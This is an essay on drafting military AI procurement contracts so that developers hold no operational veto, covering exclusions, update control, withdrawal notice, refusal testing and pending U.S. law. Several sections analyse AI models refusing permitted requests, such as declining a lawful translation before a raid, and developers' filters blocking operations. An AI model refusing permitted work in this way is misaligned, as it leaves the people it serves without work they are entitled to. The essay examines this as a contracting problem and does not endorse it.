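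Armies have always depended on others for supplies. In 2022 Switzerland twice refused to let Germany pass on Swiss-made ammunition for the anti-aircraft guns that Germany had given Ukraine. Germany paid for a new production line, and deliveries began in September 2023. Ukraine's gunners were short of ammunition in the meantime, but the Swiss government did not command them. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let an American division cross its territory into northern Iraq. The invasion began without the division, whose equipment went to Kuwait instead, but the Pentagon still commanded it.

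Software licences support the same conclusion. Berger asks whether Microsoft, having objected to one use of Azure, should also worry about governments' use of Word, Excel and Windows. Most headquarters would struggle to work for a day without these programs. If dependence amounted to command, Microsoft would have shared command of most Western armies for decades without ever refusing them anything.

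The government has a good answer to the comparison with fuel. A refinery can't take back diesel it has delivered, and it doesn't know where the diesel will be used. A company that hosts a live service can watch how the customer uses it and can turn it off. Starlink's staff could see the coverage of a battlefield on a map and shut off parts of it. Military commanders would also worry about a fuel company that could close every tank remotely and asked where each one was going.

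That answer succeeds, but it changes the argument. The danger then comes from the company's ability to cut off supply and its questions about each use, and dependence only determines how much damage the company can do with them. Anthropic had no way to cut off Claude Gov, while SpaceX could cut off its service in Ukraine. SpaceX would have had just as much power without a rule against offensive use.

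When a military depends on hosted services, the people who provide them also risk retaliation. Russia told the United Nations in September 2022 that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" might become a legitimate target. Hathaway and colleagues examine this risk for Starlink.

States have mostly treated dependence as a reason to buy more than one system. Poland, which pays for about half of Ukraine's Starlink terminals, also uses other military and commercial satellites. "In wartime, you want redundancy," its foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, told Reuters. Redundancy costs more and takes time to build when one supplier is far ahead of the rest. Ukraine was still looking for a backup to Starlink in 2025, three years after the outage near Kherson, and its drone units still had no adequate backup when the speed limit took effect in October 2026.

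## Writing contract terms that keep command with the military

In October 2026, Ukraine's drone units learned of a speed limit on their satellite terminals only when their drones lost connection. A contracting officer and a developer's lawyer can spare a headquarters a similar surprise by agreeing in advance who may limit a model, how, and with how much warning.

In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. He ordered agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reported this as a bar on companies withdrawing a deployed model. But the memorandum directs agencies,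 so it binds a developer only once an agency writes the term into a contract.

The order concerns what a company is able to do, so it plainly covers remote shutdowns and filters that the developer runs. It is less clear whether it covers a fixed exclusion that the developer cannot enforce. A law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), presents it as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit the government's use of their products. But the text covers only companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, and agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

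### Which uses to exclude

The parties can describe an excluded use by its name, by what the model would do, or by where the model runs.

A name such as "lethal autonomous warfare" is short and easy to defend in public, but lawyers will disagree about what it covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would also count the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as part of the weapon. An exclusion of autonomous weapons would then cover that software even when it runs in an office, whereas on a more traditional view it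 covers only the drone.

Describing the prohibited act takes more words but gives a staff lawyer more detail to apply. The contract might forbid using the model to choose a target and start an attack that no person has approved. It should also state whether the ban covers writing code for a weapon that does this, because the officer planning her drone strike wanted the model only to write code, not to fly the drone. This kind of exclusion fails when people follow its wording but defeat its purpose, for example when one click approves forty targets.

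A limit on where the model runs is the easiest to check. OpenAI relies partly on such a limit by keeping its models off computers in the field. But a model in the cloud can still write software that runs on a drone.

When exclusions are badly drafted, two headquarters can give different answers to the same request. The parties can check for this before signing by having several lawyers on each side apply the draft to a dozen invented missions and comparing their decisions.

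### Who interprets the exclusion

If the developer decides what an exclusion in the contract means, it can stop the military from interpreting it so narrowly that it has no effect. But then a headquarters has to ask the company about every borderline mission, which amounts to case-by-case approval. If the military interprets the exclusion, its own lawyer can answer within minutes and the company never hears of the mission. The developer will object that the military is judging its own compliance in secret.

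A reasonable compromise is for the military's reading of the terms to govern during operations and for an outsider with a security clearance to review a sample of borderline cases every few months. The standard disputes clause in federal contracts similarly requires the contractor to keep performing while a disagreement is resolved. The parties to a prototype agreement like Anthropic's would have to add that duty themselves.

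If the military is reading the exclusion too generously, its log of borderline requests will contain hardly any refusals. The company's phone records will show calls from planning staffs if it has drifted into approving missions.

### Whether anyone can grant exceptions

An exclusion with no exceptions best protects the chain of command, because nobody has to decide whether a particular mission qualifies for an exception. It also leaves the least flexibility in an emergency. Letting the developer grant exceptions by telephone restores the approval role that the Pentagon complained about. Amending the contract weeks ahead to permit a whole class of uses is safer, because that is ordinary procurement.

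The government could also hold the power to make exceptions itself, as it does under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. According to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence bill (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026), senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the directive's review process for an "urgent military need". The 2026 defence act requires the department to notify the defence committees in Congress of a waiver within 30 days, with its reasons and the waiver's expected duration. A contract could likewise let one named official suspend an exclusion in writing for three days and tell the developer afterwards, without giving a reason.

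A developer that objects over reliability should be able to agree to that, provided the government accepts the risk in writing. One that objects on moral grounds probably won't agree, because its model would still do the thing it objected to.

Exceptions of this kind fail when they become routine, which a quarterly count would reveal. Basumallik and colleagues want the department to report again when a waiver outlasts its expected term. For the same reason, extending an exception should require a new signature.

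### Disclosing and testing built-in refusals

A contract can leave the military to discover the model's refusals in use, require the developer to describe the kinds of requests it trained the model to decline, or make acceptance depend on a test. Discovery in use takes little effort from the developer but is bad for everyone else. Descriptions help planners, although they only cover what the developer intended. The developer may also worry that descriptions will help people get around its safeguards, so they may belong in a classified annex.

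An acceptance test needs a number, which the phrase "minimal refusal rates" in the OpenAI document lacked. Suppose the contract allows the model to refuse at most 1% of permitted, time-critical requests. The evaluators try 300 such requests and the model refuses none. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so they can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. To show the same for a limit of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 requests without a refusal. These figures assume that the test requests are independent and resemble real ones, and the second assumption is the harder to meet.

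The parties can't count on government standards to do this. In NSPM-11 the President gave officials until October 3, 2026 to submit standard test methods for White House review. Congress separately ordered an assessment framework for the Pentagon's AI models, but according to Basumallik and colleagues, the framework isn't due until June 2027 and the assessments of major systems until January 2028. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year, so a model used by a small targeting cell could fall outside the definition.

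After acceptance, the logs will show whether the model refuses more than the contract allows. An earlier sign of excessive refusals is staff trading tips on how to phrase requests so that the model will answer.

### Who controls updates

If the developer can install updates without the military's approval, the military gets improvements and security fixes quickly, but a task that worked before an update may fail after it. If the military has to approve each version, it keeps control but also has to do the testing. It could also keep one version for years, though that model would soon fall behind newer ones.

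Acceptance by the military fits NSPM-11 best, as long as the contract defines an update broadly enough. A draft bill from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) has a useful list of what to include. It covers unauthorised alterations to training data, safety filters, monitoring systems, update mechanisms and system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. A contract should apply the list to the developer's own changes too, because a tighter filter can stop an operation just as a new model can.

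Urgent security repairs need a separate rule, since waiting a month for tests could leave a vulnerability open. The developer could make the repair at once, while notifying the military and giving it the means to reverse the change. Later notice would not be enough during an operation. PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a summary by a bill-tracking service, describes a Senate provision that would require contractors to list their AI components before a contract is awarded and report changes within 48 hours. Those reports would help an auditor, but a two-hour raid may end before the military learns of a change.

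To catch an unannounced change, the military can send the same few hundred test requests to the live system every day. If the answers suddenly shift, it has reason to ask the developer or the cloud host what changed.

### How much notice precedes withdrawal

A developer that fears being complicit in an abuse will want to leave at once if the military breaks the terms, but a commander never wants to lose a working model in the middle of a campaign.

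The two interests are easier to reconcile if the contract separates the developer's future work from the copy already in use. The developer could stop supplying new versions and engineers immediately, while the military kept running the accepted version, still subject to the exclusions, until it had a replacement. This has a drawback for the developer, which would spend some months supporting a customer that it believes has broken the agreement.

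The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, which is a plausible starting figure for a notice period. A headquarters can get a better estimate by switching the model off during an exercise and timing how long the staff take to work normally again. If no substitute has passed its tests halfway through the notice period, the period is too short.

Notice from the developer covers only part of the risk of losing a model. NSPM-11 directs agencies to terminate the contracts of companies with an offending pattern of conduct, including contracts on which those companies are subcontractors. A headquarters could therefore lose a model because of a decision in Washington, as civilian agencies did in February 2026.

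### What replaces the model

The military can keep a second company's model running, keep an old version of the first company's model, or go back to doing the work by hand. A second model offers the most protection and costs the most. NSPM-11 requires agencies to revise their buying procedures so that they can bring in advanced models from several vendors. It also lets them adapt open-source models or build their own, which may be the only option for a use that all the leading developers exclude.

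An old version of the model costs little to keep and protects against withdrawal, but not against refusal, because it has the same exclusions and refuses mostly the same requests as the new one. Manual work requires people who remember how to do it.

Plans for replacing the main model usually fail without anyone noticing. The contract includes a second model, but nobody has logged in to it for months and it isn't connected to the data the staff need. A drill in which the staff must plan a mission without the main model would reveal these problems in an afternoon.

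### Three ways to write the central clause

A clause that permits any lawful use has several merits. Planners need to know only the law that already binds them, the same rule covers every vendor's model, and the company has nothing to interpret. The clause also avoids a problem with blanket prohibitions. No supplier can foresee every operation, so a prohibition may block a use that the company would have accepted if it had known the facts.

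But under such a clause, the department's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret, and the developer has little ground to object. The clause also doesn't remove trained refusals and filters. It may even make them worse, since a developer that can't write its limits into a contract has a reason to train them into the model, where officers will discover them only when it refuses a request. If refusals become more common from one version to the next while the contract lists no exclusions, the developer has probably done this.

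Planners can read the limits in a contract that combines fixed exclusions with a no-veto clause, the combination Anthropic says it offered. The military gives up some uses of the model in exchange for the company's written promise to claim no say over lawful operations. The military then has to find another tool for the excluded uses, and the two sides may disagree about what the exclusions cover.

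Terms that restate existing law are the easiest to sign, because the company can point to a limit and the department gives up almost nothing. They can also exclude very little. OpenAI's contract, for instance, restricts autonomous weapons only where law or policy requires human control. The policy it cites, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who explains that this does not mean manual control. A person may assess the area and launch a weapon that then operates alone. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the directive also prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. If the directive is the only relevant policy, the clause may apply to few cases.

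A developer with weak contract language has to rely more on technical controls, as OpenAI does with its filters, and those controls give the company the means to stop an operation.

| | Any lawful use | Fixed exclusions with a no-veto clause | Restated law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles a borderline case | The department's lawyers | Whoever the contract names | The department's lawyers, unless the contract names someone else |
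| If the law changes | Permitted uses change with it | The exclusions stay | Depends on whether the contract fixes the date of the law it cites |
| If the model refuses a permitted task | No remedy without a separate term | No remedy without a separate term | No remedy without a separate term |
| Likeliest failure | Limits move into training and filters | Disputes over definitions | The limit excludes almost nothing |

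### What a no-veto clause achieves if the model still refuses

Suppose a contract gives the developer no right to approve, delay or prevent any lawful operation. Before a raid, an officer asks the model to translate intercepted messages, which the contract permits, and the model declines. The company hasn't broken the no-veto clause, because it claimed no such right and nobody there made a decision, but the officer still has no translation.

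The clause does bar the company from defending the refusal as its prerogative, and it bars the company's engineers from making a repair conditional on hearing about the raid and approving of it. An executive who had tightened a filter to stop the raid would have put the company in breach. On the question of command, the clause is good evidence that the company has no right to block operations, but it is not evidence of what the company or its model can block in practice.

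The contract helps the officer only if it treats the refusal of a permitted task as a defect. It could reduce the price when refusals exceed the tested rate and let a government official override any filter. A developer would reasonably resist promising no refusals at all, since nobody can train a model that precisely. Correcting a trained refusal takes a new version of the model, so even a good repair clause won't fix it overnight. For that night's raid, the officer would need a second model or a linguist.

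### Who should draw the limits

On one view, the elected government should decide how the country fights, because it answers for the result. In NSPM-11, President Trump traced public trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. Voters can remove a president but not the board of an AI company. If one supplier may forbid autonomous strikes on principle, another might forbid helping a particular ally, and military policy would then depend on which company had the best model that year.

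The opposing view is that a maker may decline uses for which its product isn't safe, and that it often knows the product's faults better than the buyer. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa who studies military ethics, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that developers have a responsibility for the actions of the AI systems they create. A developer with that responsibility needs some freedom to refuse. Supporters of this view add that existing law does not yet deal with what the technology makes possible. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that current law is not keeping up and that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said a policy on AI can be out of date six months after someone writes it.

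How a contract should treat an exclusion depends partly on the company's reason for it. If the company says the model is unreliable, the Pentagon can test that claim. The contract should then name the test and a review date, and the exclusion should end if the model passes. A test can't end an exclusion based on a moral objection. In that case the company is declining to sell something, and the government's proper response is to buy it elsewhere.

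That answer assumes the Pentagon can find another supplier. But OpenAI wrote that its red lines, including those on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, are "generally shared by several other frontier labs". If every leading developer refuses the same use, the Pentagon can't go to a competitor, and a handful of companies have in effect set a limit on the armed forces. The democratic objection is strongest in that case, even though none of the companies can veto a particular operation.

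The democratic argument is weaker where Congress has not legislated, because "elected government" then means the executive's own policies. The Pentagon can rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons, and its deputy secretary can waive parts of it. A president is still more accountable than a company's chief executive, but a developer that gives up its exclusion relying on a Pentagon directive has no assurance that the directive will last as long as the contract.

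### Limits set by Congress

A statute would address much of both sides' case because it would have democratic authority, apply to every supplier and be harder to change than a directive. The advocacy group ARI wants Congress to set "the rules of the road" for high-risk military uses. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the last revision of the weapons directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by putting into law that humans are central to decisions to use force.

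Any new statutory rules would likely come through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence bill. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reported that the House passed its version in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212. The Senate Armed Services Committee had finished its version in June. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the committee's text rather than a bill passed by the full Senate. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to add firm limits in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Both versions are therefore proposals, and a contract should not cite either as law.

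The House markup would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The policy would have to "preserve existing human command responsibility" and include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force. The Senate committee's text is much more detailed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous systems would need human supervision, a means of intervention or termination, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The text would ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. It would also make the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds, responsible for checking that systems work in realistic conditions.

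Even the Senate version would not replace Anthropic's exclusions. It largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, so the officer's drones might well comply even if nobody approved each strike, as long as someone could supervise them and call them off. The Arms Control Association also found the bill's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. A developer with stricter views would still want its own clause. As these accounts describe them, the bill's provisions on autonomous weapons would not settle whether the Pentagon may accept such a clause.

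Congress also risks writing rules that become outdated. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), in which Senator Slotkin's office summarizes one of the bills, argues that law must anticipate the technology, not just keep pace with it, which would be hard for an annual bill to do. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a more modest safeguard, a clause that would make the rules expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed them.

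### The pending revision of Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive is changing on a separate timetable. The January 2023 version requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. In NSPM-11, President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. It is not clear from the public record whether a revised version exists, so a lawyer should check before citing the directive in a contract.

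How the contract cites the directive matters more now that the directive may change every year. If the contract cites the 2023 text by date, that standard still applies between the parties even if the Pentagon relaxes its policy. If it cites the directive "as amended", the Pentagon can change the limit on its own. The Pentagon might reasonably insist on that wording, since it doesn't want a different weapons policy for each supplier, but the developer should then not tell the public that it has secured a fixed limit.

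### One clause in three drafts

The officer's headquarters is buying a model, and the developer's lawyer sends a clause on autonomous strikes:

> The Government shall not use the Model for lethal autonomous warfare, as the Contractor defines that term from time to time, unless the Contractor approves the use.

On the night of the strike, the officer has to telephone the company, where someone hears about the vehicles and decides whether to approve. The company can also widen its definition halfway through a campaign. This is case-by-case approval, and it gives the company an operational veto if the headquarters has no other way to get the code in time.

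The contracting officer strikes that out and proposes the opposite:

> The Government may use the Model for any lawful purpose. The Contractor retains full discretion over the safeguards it operates.

A contract can remove the developer's right to forbid a use but leave it able to block that use. For example, an officer may no longer need the developer's permission, yet the developer's filter blocks her request. If the filter acted on a general setting, the block is a product defect. But an executive who learned of the strike could have the filter changed that evening to stop it. The developer can therefore still veto an operation, and the contract no longer warns the officer about that power.

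After some argument, the two lawyers agree on a longer text:

> 1. The Government shall not use the Model to select a target and begin an attack on it unless a person has approved that attack. This includes using the Model to write software for that purpose.
> 2. The Government interprets paragraph 1. The Contractor may dispute an interpretation afterwards but shall keep performing in the meantime.
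> 3. The Contractor has no right to approve, delay or prevent any lawful operation. It shall not change the Model or its filters without the Government's written acceptance.
> 4. If the Contractor withdraws, the Government may keep using the accepted version for 180 days, subject to paragraph 1.

Now the staff lawyer reads the contract's first paragraph and tells the officer, without calling the company, that she can't use this model for the code. The commander may still order the strike with software from another source, so the developer has limited its product and has no part in his decision. He has lost a tool, perhaps the best one available for the job, but his government agreed to that when it signed the contract. The contract still needs an annex with the acceptance test for refusals, because the third paragraph won't make the model answer a permitted request.

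The contracting officer would probably need approval from senior officials to sign these terms, since Hegseth's January instruction calls for an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. The developer's lawyer might also ask to let the Contractor interpret paragraph 1, and the officer would have to consult those officials again about that change.
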